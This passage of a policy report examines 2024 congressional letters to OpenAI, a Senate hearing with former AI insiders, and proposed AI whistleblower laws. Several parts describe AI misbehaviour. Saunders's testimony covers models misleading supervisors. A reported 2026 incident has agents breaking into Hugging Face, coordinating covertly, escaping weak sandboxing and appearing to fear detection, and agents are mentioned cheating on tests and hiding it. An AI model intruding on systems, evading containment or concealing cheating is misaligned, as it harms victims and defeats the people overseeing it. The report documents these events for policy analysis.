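The senators then asked whether independent experts could test models before release, and whether OpenAI would commit to letting federal agencies test its next major model before it went on sale. Kwon wrote that the company was "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The remaining questions covered the theft of models, misuse after release, public assessments of past models' effects, and the safety commitments OpenAI had made to the White House in 2023.

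### Grassley's letter, and Warren and Trahan's

Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI on July 19 and 29 and asked for its past and current employment agreements. When OpenAI did not provide them, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 with three questions and asked for answers within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language, and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed it. The last question was about any SEC investigations of OpenAI since 2023.

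The question about permission was well chosen. If employees needed consent to contact the government, as the whistleblowers alleged, the company's records would show whether any had asked and been refused. A count of zero would have been harder to interpret, since employees may not ask a company for permission to report it.

Altman responded publicly the same day. He said that in May OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity. A spokesperson added that the company had since updated its documents, but OpenAI had not yet given Grassley's staff the records they requested, according to a *Washington Post* article in the Press Herald (2024).

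On August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent the most searching of the three letters. Warren and Trahan (2024) used Kwon's reply to ask narrower questions. They asked how many reports OpenAI's hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for making one. They also asked whether the handbook or an employment contract took precedence if the two conflicted. They requested copies of both, along with the notices that OpenAI said it had sent to staff in May and July.

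Kwon had also mentioned a Deployment Safety Board that approved the release of models above a certain level of ability. Warren and Trahan asked what the level was, who could veto a release, and when OpenAI had bypassed its own safety checks. They cited a 2022 case in which Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. On government testing, they asked whether the AI Safety Institute could delay or stop a release. Finally, they asked whether the board had ever required Altman to sell a holding in a company that did business with OpenAI, or to stay out of a decision because of one.

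In the table, "not known" means that published accounts of OpenAI's replies do not settle the point.

| Question | OpenAI's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Schatz and four colleagues** | | |
| Will OpenAI honour the 20% promise? | Yes, over multiple years | Partly answered: no figures |
| Will it enforce nondisparagement terms? | No, unless they are mutual | Answered |
| Will it drop other penalties for critics? | Gave up the right to cancel vested equity | Partly answered: share sales not known |
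| How can employees raise concerns? | Anonymous hotline; handbook bans retaliation | Answered |
| Have they raised concerns about cybersecurity? | | Not known |
| Do outside experts test models before release? | It consulted more than 100 on GPT-4o | Answered |
| Will the government test the next model? | Agreement under discussion | Partly answered |
| **Grassley** | | |
| Past and current agreements, requested in July | No documents by August 1 | Not answered at that date |
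| Has OpenAI changed the agreements? | Yes, it voided terms and updated documents | Partly answered: copies not known |
| Employees' requests to speak to authorities; SEC investigations | | Not known |
| **Warren and Trahan** | | |
| Hotline reports, bypassed safety checks, Altman's investments | | Not known |

OpenAI mostly answered questions about its policies. There is little sign that it answered the questions that called for counts, copies or dates, which would have given outsiders facts they could check.

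### What became of the 20%

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*. The blogger thezvi quotes its findings on the Superalignment team in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said that most of this came from the oldest group of machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

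OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. The magazine's four sources may overlap with Kahn's six, so the two reports may not be fully independent. Still, both reports found that the team got far less than a fifth, and Murati's reported remark suggests that at least one senior executive had never expected to meet the target.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the last. The third reading would fit the *New Yorker*'s figures, and the four years do not end until July 2027. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so the team could not receive the rest. All that remains of the promise is the version Altman gave in August 2024, which spreads the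 computing power across the whole company. Tech Brew notes that a representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the *New Yorker* asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

The senators could have asked for the team's allocation in each quarter since July 2023, as a share of the computing power OpenAI held at the start. The company set budgets quarterly, so it should have had the numbers. Kahn had reported the shortfall and the ambiguity two months before the senators wrote.

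### Did the letters change anything?

The dates suggest that the letters mostly recorded changes OpenAI had already made. It introduced its hotline in March 2024, before the scandal, and voided the exit terms in May, within days of Piper's first article. It sent staff a further notice and revised its documents in July. By then it was facing the SEC complaint, the *Post*'s coverage and questions from Grassley's staff, and any of these could have prompted the revision. The letters did reveal some details, such as the exception for mutual agreements.

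The strongest evidence that the letters had an effect concerns government testing. Altman announced a planned agreement with the AI Safety Institute on August 1, and VentureBeat linked his statement to the senators' letter. The institute announced the signed agreement on August 29. But Altman said that talks were already under way, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reports that Anthropic reached an agreement at the same time, although the senators' letter was not addressed to it. OpenAI would therefore probably have signed without the letter, though the letter may have led Altman to commit publicly a few weeks sooner. The agreement gave the institute early access to new models, but not the power to stop a release, which Warren and Trahan had asked about.

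The letters may have had more effect inside Congress. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's retreat did not change the law, so any other AI company could still offer its employees the same contract. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and his office lists his 2024 letter as part of the bill's background. But Bullock and Arnold trace the bill to the controversy over the exit agreements, which began before any member of Congress wrote to OpenAI. The letter is therefore better evidence of Grassley's earlier interest in the issue than of its own influence on the bill.

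Members sent more letters in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025, Schatz and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, led letters asking eight AI companies for regular safety disclosures (Office of Senator Britt, 2025). In September 2026, Casar (2026) told Altman that OpenAI's reply to questions about that summer's security incidents was "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he wanted. Casar was in the minority and had no subpoena power, so he complained in a second letter.

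## Taking testimony from former insiders: the September 2024 Senate hearing

Less than six weeks after Warren and Trahan wrote to OpenAI, four people who had worked inside AI companies testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Blumenthal presided over the hearing on September 17, 2024, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024). It was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Altman had testified at the first, in May 2023. In the Tech Policy Press transcript, Hawley complained that the executives who had testified to the subcommittee always seemed to have a financial interest in their "rosy predictions". He wanted to test those predictions against the accounts of people who had seen the work.

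Blumenthal and Hawley were also advancing a framework for an AI law, which they had published a year earlier. It would license companies that develop high-risk AI, create an independent body to oversee them, require transparency and watermarks (signals that identify AI-generated content), and make companies liable for harm. Three of the four witnesses praised the framework in their written testimony. Blumenthal said the text of a bill would be ready "very, very shortly".

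### What Saunders saw at OpenAI

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became Superalignment, and resigned in February 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) described long periods when flaws in OpenAI's security would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Anyone who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so he expected foreign governments to try to steal one.

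Saunders's claim about flaws in OpenAI's access controls was probably the closest the hearing came to a new fact. He had worked behind those controls, and OpenAI could have confirmed or refuted the claim from its own records. But he did not allege a theft. He also did not say what the flaws were, how long they lasted or whether OpenAI had fixed them, and no senator asked.

He also told Blumenthal that he had watched OpenAI set release dates and promise them to customers before deciding how much safety work to do. He said the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed researchers down, because it wanted to maintain "research velocity".

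Saunders explained the purpose of the Superalignment team's safety work. Human supervisors train current models by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing, which works as long as the supervisors can tell good behaviour from bad. A sufficiently capable system could earn the same reward by misleading them, or behave well in training and differently after release. The team was supposed to find a method that would still work for such a system, but Saunders said "we had to figure it out as we went along".

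From these experiences he inferred that OpenAI might well miss dangerous abilities in future models and that it would not be ready in time. Blumenthal read out part of Jan Leike's resignation statement and asked whether the witnesses agreed. Saunders, who had reported to Leike, listed unsolved problems. He said OpenAI needed to prevent the theft of its models and had no reliable defence against jailbreaking, in which users get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would therefore be hard to release safely.

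Saunders's most alarming example required no inside knowledge. He said that o1, which OpenAI had announced five days earlier, was the company's first model to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI (2024) had published its safety report on o1 with the announcement. The company rated the risk as medium, reasoning that such experts already know a great deal and that non-experts could not use the model to create a threat. The Decoder had reported this separately, but did not mention it in *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*.

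### AGI in three years

Saunders considered it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His main evidence was the pace of recent progress. In high school he had spent years training for an international programming contest, and OpenAI's models had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal.

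According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, a version of the model reached the gold-medal standard when it could submit 10,000 answers to each problem, but finished around the middle of the field under the contest's limit of 50. Programming contests also have well-defined problems and automatic marking, which most paid work lacks. Saunders acknowledged that "significant gaps" remained.

Saunders's "as little as three years" was an earliest date, given without a probability. He gave a probability only at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal asked for predictions of when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said there was at least a 10% chance that a "catastrophically dangerous" system would appear within about three years, though he thought it would more likely take longer. This is a different forecast, since a system could be dangerous without being able to do most jobs. He added that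 many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

His case for regulation does not require the forecast to be likely. A 10% chance of catastrophe would justify a great deal of preparation, which would still be useful if the danger took five or ten years to arrive. A sceptic would have to argue that the chance is far below 10%, or that rules written in 2024 would not reduce it.

### The gap Toner described

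Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) argued that the widest gap between AI insiders and everyone else was over AGI. She wrote that policymakers tended to treat it as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were entirely serious about it. Many of them thought they could build it in 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three.

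Many of the same people thought that success could be disastrous. Toner quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. There was no agreed way to measure how close a model was to AGI or to decide how much safety testing was enough, so companies racing for customers, investors and staff let launch dates determine the testing.

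AI companies often argued that it was too early to regulate because the science of AI safety was immature. Toner responded that, if so, companies also could not know that their products were safe, yet they were building and selling more powerful ones.

Amodei's estimate was public, but executives who raise billions of dollars on the promise of AGI have a reason to exaggerate how powerful it will be. Toner's evidence that their staff believed it too came from her time on the board and years of conversations in the industry. Her account is valuable because outsiders can't easily hear what researchers tell one another. But "many" and "some" are her impressions, and she offered no survey or count. She made no prediction of her own and said she did not know how long there was to prepare.

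Toner had also written that she learned at OpenAI "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she meant, she gave two examples that the press had already reported. One was Microsoft's unapproved use of GPT-4 in India, which Warren and Trahan had raised in their letter. She said it reached tens of thousands of users. The other was OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o the day before a Google event, amid complaints from staff that they could not do all the safety work the company had promised. That launch happened six months after she left, so she was relaying other people's accounts of it. Confidentiality obligations limited what else she could tell the senators.

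Hawley then tried to establish whether Altman had misled the subcommittee. He read out an assurance from Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, that OpenAI tests extensively and brings in outside experts before it releases any new system, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner replied that it could accurately describe the company's activities, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or it might get the finished product two weeks before launch, and Altman's assurance was vague enough to be true in both cases.

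### Mitchell on data, Harris on self-regulation

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had worked at Microsoft and then at Google, where she founded a team on ethical AI. By 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, but she testified in a personal capacity. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) traced her concern to a 2015 experiment in which she gave an image-captioning system a series of photographs of a huge explosion at an oil storage depot, which had injured dozens of people. The system generated a comment on how great it was, because its training data were full of cheerful captions.

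Her main claim was that many harms are predictable from the data. A model can probably generate pictures of children if its training data include them, and the same is true of instructions for hacking computers or building bombs. She wanted researchers to change the data in controlled ways, train a model on each version and compare how the models behave, repeating the tests as models grow. In reply to Padilla, she compared current practice to baking without a recipe and without knowing what each ingredient does to the cake.

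In Mitchell's experience, companies had little interest in such work. At Google, promotions and raises depended on launching things, and "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She and her colleagues got around this by inventing the model card, a document that sets out a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Teams could release a model card, and that counted as a launch. But she told Blumenthal that companies usually excluded their responsible-AI staff from critical decisions about a technology.

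David Evan Harris worked from 2018 to 2023 on Facebook and Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams, neither of which still existed when he testified. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, called voluntary self-regulation "a myth". His example was Facebook's decision to cut back on viral videos in 2018, which it later reversed to compete with TikTok after losing the audience to it. One case is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it illustrates the competitive pressure that Saunders and Toner also described. Harris said that people at two of the biggest technology companies compared regulators to a bear that eats only the slowest runner, meaning that a company needed only to do slightly better on safety than its worst competitor.

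Harris's most useful first-hand evidence was about lobbying. He had helped draft two California bills against election deepfakes, and had seen industry lobbyists arrive at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which made requirements optional. He attached statements from ten chief executives in favour of regulation to his testimony and sarcastically suggested that their lobbyists had not heard about them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on the day of the hearing, but a federal judge struck them down the following year.

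### Disagreements about AGI and open models

The witnesses agreed that Congress should act, but disagreed about what AGI was and whether it made sense to discuss it. Mitchell told Blumenthal that she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean in an AI system. In her written testimony she called "general purpose" a myth, arguing that a company that uses the phrase has not specified which tasks its system can do. She preferred separate models for particular tasks, because researchers can check each one against a known purpose and dataset.

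Toner's written testimony partly answered Mitchell. Toner agreed that experts contest the definition of AGI, but thought that policy did not depend on it. Companies were spending billions of dollars to build machines that could do a growing share of human work, and they seemed to be making progress. Even if Mitchell was right that "human-level" is a poor scientific concept, Congress would still have to deal with the machines. The leading companies also had no commercial reason to adopt Mitchell's alternative. She did identify a real drawback of generality, though, because nobody can test a system thoroughly for every task it might perform.

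Mitchell and Harris both played down the dispute over whether present harms or future catastrophes should come first. Mitchell thought that the solutions were "largely the same", since careful study of training data would help to predict both discrimination and deception. Harris, who was trained as a sociologist, had attended conferences full of researchers who feared that AI could eliminate humanity, and found that they also wanted liability, licensing and labels for AI-generated content. The overlap is only partial. Licensing could apply to both kinds of danger, but labeling a fake video would not stop a government from stealing a model, or a model from deceiving its testers.

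A sharper disagreement arose over models that anyone can download. Researchers at Stanford had found in December 2023 that data used to train image generators contained child sexual abuse material. Harris said that Hugging Face still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on thousands of such images, and that users had uploaded dozens more versions after the original was removed. Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, answered that she had not known this. She added that searching a dataset for illegal images can itself break the law. Axios (2024) covered Harris's criticism two days later. Harris wanted no exemption for downloadable models in any AI law, because developers can never recall them. Mitchell favoured degrees of openness, such as giving access only to users who identify themselves or complete training.

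### What the senators asked

Seven senators took part, according to *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account from Princeton's CITP by someone who was in the room. They came and went during a floor vote, and none argued that Congress should leave the industry alone. Blumenthal asked most of the questions, covering whistleblowers, incentives for safety staff, foreign interference in elections, child abuse imagery and whether rules would hold back innovation.

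Toner told Hawley that competition with China had become an all-purpose excuse for avoiding regulation. She said China already regulated its own AI industry heavily and faced economic trouble and American restrictions on chip exports. Saunders thought lax security was the greater danger to an American lead, because a foreign government could steal the best models. He also expected that a large AI disaster would damage the industry as Chernobyl had damaged nuclear power.

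Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, asked whether the government could regulate a technology its own staff did not understand. Mitchell thought the government could hire experts, but they would have to turn down million-dollar pay packages. Toner knew people who wanted to work for the government but had given up on its hiring process. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to scepticism. He asked what good a licence would do, interrupted long answers, and told the panel that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about".

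Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota spoke mostly about her bills on election deepfakes and payment for journalists. Alex Padilla of California asked about the AI Safety Institute's new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner welcomed the agreements but pointed out that most of the testing would happen in private, so Congress would have to ask the institute whether it was getting the access, money and staff it needed.

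Marsha Blackburn asked about the difference between systems that think and systems that act. Toner explained that companies could already turn a chatbot into an agent with some extra software. She said agents were still "pretty basic", but that as far as she knew every leading company was working on them. Nobody followed up, although the subject bore more directly on the events of 2026 than anything else the senators asked about that afternoon.

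### OpenAI's position and the choice of witnesses

No one spoke for OpenAI at the hearing. The Decoder reported Saunders's criticisms alongside the company's earlier denial that it had taken shortcuts in testing GPT-4o, but that denial did not cover his claim about stolen models. The day before the hearing, however, OpenAI had announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter. Less than two hours before the hearing began, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman would leave the committee. OpenAI (2025) later stated that the committee could delay a major release until it had resolved any safety concerns.

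The committee had existed since May and had just completed a 90-day review, so an announcement was due anyway, although the timing makes it look like a response to the hearing. The announcement did change who could stop a release, but it did not set a standard that a model had to meet. The committee also still belonged to the company's own board, making it the kind of internal guardrail that Toner had called fragile.

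A more general objection is that former employees are a self-selected group, since people who quit and then agree to testify are likely to be more worried than those who stay. Blumenthal told the panel that all of them had left their companies over safety. That fits Saunders well, but Google had dismissed Mitchell, and Toner left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Altman. Two senators who wanted regulation had convened the hearing, and it included nobody who thought OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

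The objection matters most for claims about what insiders in general believe, such as the timelines that Toner reported. It matters much less for Saunders's claim about security, because his reasons for leaving don't affect whether hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4. Insiders also faced pressure not to criticise OpenAI. Until May 2024 its exit agreements discouraged former staff from doing so, and current staff had jobs and shares to lose. The subcommittee could have reduced the problem by asking OpenAI to respond in writing to each factual allegation, or by seeking confidential interviews with people who still worked there.

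The witnesses' knowledge was also becoming outdated. Toner had left OpenAI ten months before the hearing and Saunders seven, so neither could say from experience whether the company's security had improved since.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Saunders's three years end in September 2027. By December 2026 AI agents could complete long software projects with little help, but no system outperformed people at most economically valuable work, so AGI in his sense had not arrived. The insiders Toner mentioned who thought it might take only a year were wrong. The 10-to-20-year estimate can't be judged before 2034. If AGI doesn't arrive by September 2027, that won't refute Saunders's estimate, because he gave it only a 10% chance.

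Saunders's warning about autonomous cyberattacks has held up best, though he expected them from AGI and they came from less capable systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer at the time of the hearing. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that the agents had set up their own message board to coordinate while they looked for weaknesses in other companies' systems, and that they seemed worried about being caught. Saunders had told Blumenthal two years earlier that future systems might hide their misbehaviour. The incident was serious, but it was not the catastrophe he had assigned a probability to.

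It is harder to say whether Saunders was right about OpenAI's security. According to Casar, the company's own account of the summer's incidents revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning that it had failed to isolate the models properly during tests. That is consistent with Saunders's complaint that security gave way to speed. But his 2024 testimony was about people stealing models, and in 2026 the models got out, so the 2026 incidents do not confirm the failure he described.

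The evidence for Mitchell's approach is mixed. She had named hacking instructions as the kind of training data that makes harmful behaviour predictable, and advised against general systems whose tasks nobody had specified. But models also learn from rewards, which can teach them tactics that the training data doesn't describe. Studying the data alone might not have revealed that agents would cheat on a test and try to conceal it. Toner's judgement that China was not about to overtake the United States was still correct in December 2026, when American companies had the strongest models.

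### The witnesses' recommendations

The Decoder reported that the panel unanimously wanted six measures, but the six came from Toner's testimony, and the other witnesses' lists only partly overlapped with hers. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* noted that several AI bills were already awaiting floor votes, which makes it harder to trace later legislation to the hearing. Transparency, licensing, an oversight body, liability and watermarks had all been in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework for a year, so their appearance in a later bill would be weak evidence of the witnesses' influence. Whistleblower protection would be better evidence because it was not in Blumenthal's summary of the framework.

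| No. | Recommendation | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal protection for employees who report serious risks, even if the company has broken no law, and a government office for them to contact | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell |
| 2 | Compulsory disclosure by developers, for example of training data, safety tests and incidents | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell |
| 3 | Independent testing before and after release, with shared results | Saunders |
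| 4 | Outside audits; Toner also wanted a federal authority to license auditors | Toner, Mitchell |
| 5 | An independent oversight body | Saunders |
| 6 | Licensing and registration of AI companies and systems | Harris |
| 7 | Clear liability for harm that AI causes | Toner, Mitchell, Harris |
| 8 | Labels and hard-to-remove marks on AI-generated content | Mitchell, Harris |
| 9 | Evidence from developers that they studied foreseeable harms in advance and that their systems treat protected groups fairly | Mitchell |
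| 10 | Federal research funding, for example on how to measure AI systems and how training data affect them | Toner, Mitchell |
| 11 | More technical experts in government, with better pay or faster hiring | Toner, Harris |
| 12 | Stricter requirements as AI systems become more capable | Saunders, Toner |
| 13 | No exemption for models that anyone can download | Harris |
| 14 | Credit and payment for people whose work trains AI models | Mitchell |

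Six days before the hearing, the Commerce Department had published a proposed rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report to the government. As part of her second recommendation, Toner asked Congress to write such requirements into law. The proposed rule was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

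## Legal protection for insiders who speak

Three of the four witnesses at the September 2024 hearing asked Congress to protect employees who report serious dangers even if the company has broken no law. Few regulations govern the development of frontier AI, so an employee can see something alarming at work and have nothing illegal to report.

Mitchell told the senators that she had to work out for herself where whistleblowing ends and breaking a nondisclosure agreement begins. She said that for an employee considering whistleblowing, it is "you and you alone against a company" with lawyers. The exchange appears in Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024). Blumenthal accepted that failing to build safety features into a product might be harmful without being illegal, so whistleblower laws might not apply.

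### Existing protection

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railroads, food and workplace safety. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of publicly traded companies, but only if their reports involve securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that another federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but covers only government employees.

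State law matters more for AI companies, and California's matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Illinois protects employees who report such dangers in good faith, but few states go that far. Judges in many states will also rule against a dismissal that violates clearly established public policy, but an employee can't easily predict whether a particular judge will find that it does.

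An employee who speaks may also face a lawsuit. Nondisclosure agreements in the technology industry are often broad. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, but the threat of a suit can be enough to keep people quiet. Trade secret law is a separate obstacle. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

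### One employee's disclosure

A hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold shows how these rules apply together. A company in California tests a new model and finds that, after some jailbreaking, it can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would disable critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think users can easily get around, and releases the model. Suppose one of the testers confidentially sends the results to a federal agency, and the company fires her.

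No federal statute about AI would protect an employee who reports that her company released a model with weak safeguards. Sarbanes-Oxley might protect her if the company is publicly traded and hid the danger from investors. Under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken a law, and the release itself probably broke none. In Bullock and Arnold's version of this case, the company also publicly misrepresents its test results. This strengthens her claim, but they still consider it highly uncertain that the company acted illegally.

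The tester could argue that her dismissal violated public policy, but she would have to sue to find out whether a judge agreed. The company could meanwhile accuse her of breaking her nondisclosure agreement and revealing trade secrets. She might not qualify for the federal immunity because she reported a danger rather than a suspected violation, and reporting even a minor regulatory breach would have given her a stronger case.

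### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced a bill to close this gap on May 15, 2025. His cosponsors were the Republicans Hawley and Blackburn and the Democrats Klobuchar, Schatz and Chris Coons of Delaware. Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar had questioned the witnesses in September 2024, and Schatz had written to OpenAI that summer. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, both from California, introduced a companion bill in the House. Obernolte was also leading an effort to block state AI laws, so support for the bill extended to members who opposed most AI regulation.

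The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers two kinds of information. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, which fits what Saunders told the Senate about OpenAI's access controls. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still covered if the belief was reasonable.

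The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines AI so broadly that it would also cover staff at a bank or hospital that uses machine learning. Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to fix the problem. The bill would also protect testimony in a congressional investigation. It does not list journalists or campaign groups as recipients, and Bullock and Arnold think that reports of highly speculative future harms would probably go unprotected as well.

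An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have the case heard by a jury. The bill uses the burdens of proof from a law for airline workers. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

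This rule could matter a lot, because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

An employee who won a case under the bill would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill does not mention equity, which may be worth more to an AI researcher than salary, though a judge could include it in the compensation. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require arbitration first. A company could still write an exit agreement like OpenAI's from 2024, but the agreement could not remove an employee's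 protection for reporting to Congress.

The tester in the hypothetical case would have a good claim under the bill. She would still have to work out which agency to approach, because the bill does not create an office to receive reports. Saunders had asked for one, and LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated office. The September 2024 hearing may have helped bring about the bill's protection for reports of dangers that break no law, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees had already asked for much the same protection in their open letter that June.

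Grassley's bill has not advanced since its introduction and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 3, 2027. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no activity. Twenty-two groups sent the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, a letter supporting the bill, according to the Office of Senator Grassley. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, but senators file hundreds of amendments to it and most never get a vote. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower section.

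Even supporters of whistleblower protection have put other measures first. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act. They demanded binding safety standards, independent audits and respect for state laws, and listed whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved attention.

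### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, also protects reports of some lawful dangers, but its threshold is much higher: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that the danger must also arise in one of several specified ways. The law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing such risks. The tester's report in the hypothetical case would not qualify, because it concerns only tens of millions of dollars in damage.

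The table compares reports that an employee in California might make to a government agency. None of the three measures protects a post on social media.

| Report | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke a federal law while developing AI | Yes | Only with a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| A lawful release could lead to $50 million in damage | No | No | Yes, if the danger is specific |
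| A lawful release could help someone kill hundreds with a biological weapon | No | Yes, for risk staff | Yes |
| Weak security could let a foreign government steal a model | Only if it breaks a law | Only with a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Superintelligence might one day kill everyone | No | Probably not | Probably not |

### What testifying cost Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked for nearly seven years at Facebook, now Meta, as a director of global public policy. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta filed a demand for arbitration, a private alternative to court, the same day, according to CNN's *Facebook whistleblower, ‘Careless People’ author says company’s arbitration demand is keeping her* (2025). The company said the book contained false accusations and broke an agreement she had signed. It soon obtained an order broadly forbidding her to criticise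 it. According to *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, the hearing was rushed, she did not attend it, and the order applies even to true statements.

Wynn-Williams still testified to Hawley's crime subcommittee on April 9, 2025. In her written statement, she said the order prohibited her from speaking to members of Congress and Meta was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars from her (Wynn-Williams, 2025). She accused the company of building censorship tools with the Chinese Communist Party and of briefing the party on AI from 2015. She also said Llama, Meta's AI model, had contributed to Chinese systems such as DeepSeek. She said she had documents, and she had already complained to the SEC and the Justice Department. Meta called her account old news and said it does not operate its services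 in China today.

Congress can give insiders who testify only partial protection. A witness at a legislative hearing generally has immunity from defamation suits over the testimony, and a subpoena would help rebut a claim that the witness chose to break a contract. Obstructing a committee's inquiry through threats or corrupt means is a federal crime (18 USC 1505), but the Justice Department would have to prosecute it. These protections do not cover a memoir or a television interview. A committee also cannot cancel a private arbitration or pay a witness's lawyers.

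The day after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking him to testify in reply (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Fifteen months later, in July 2026, the arbitration was still going on. Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again and announced that the subcommittee was investigating whether anyone had obstructed its inquiry. He asked for Meta's legal bills, the basis of its financial claim, and any records of efforts to monitor Wynn-Williams's statements or her family's travel. He also asked for the names of everyone Meta had pursued over a similar contract since 2016. Because Hawley chaired the subcommittee, his letter carried a more credible threat of a subpoena than the senators' letters to OpenAI had in 2024.

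Grassley's bill would have given Wynn-Williams little protection. Most of her allegations were about censorship and user data, and her memoir was not a report to the government. The bill might have protected the parts of her testimony about AI, if she reasonably believed they described a violation of federal law or a specific danger.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

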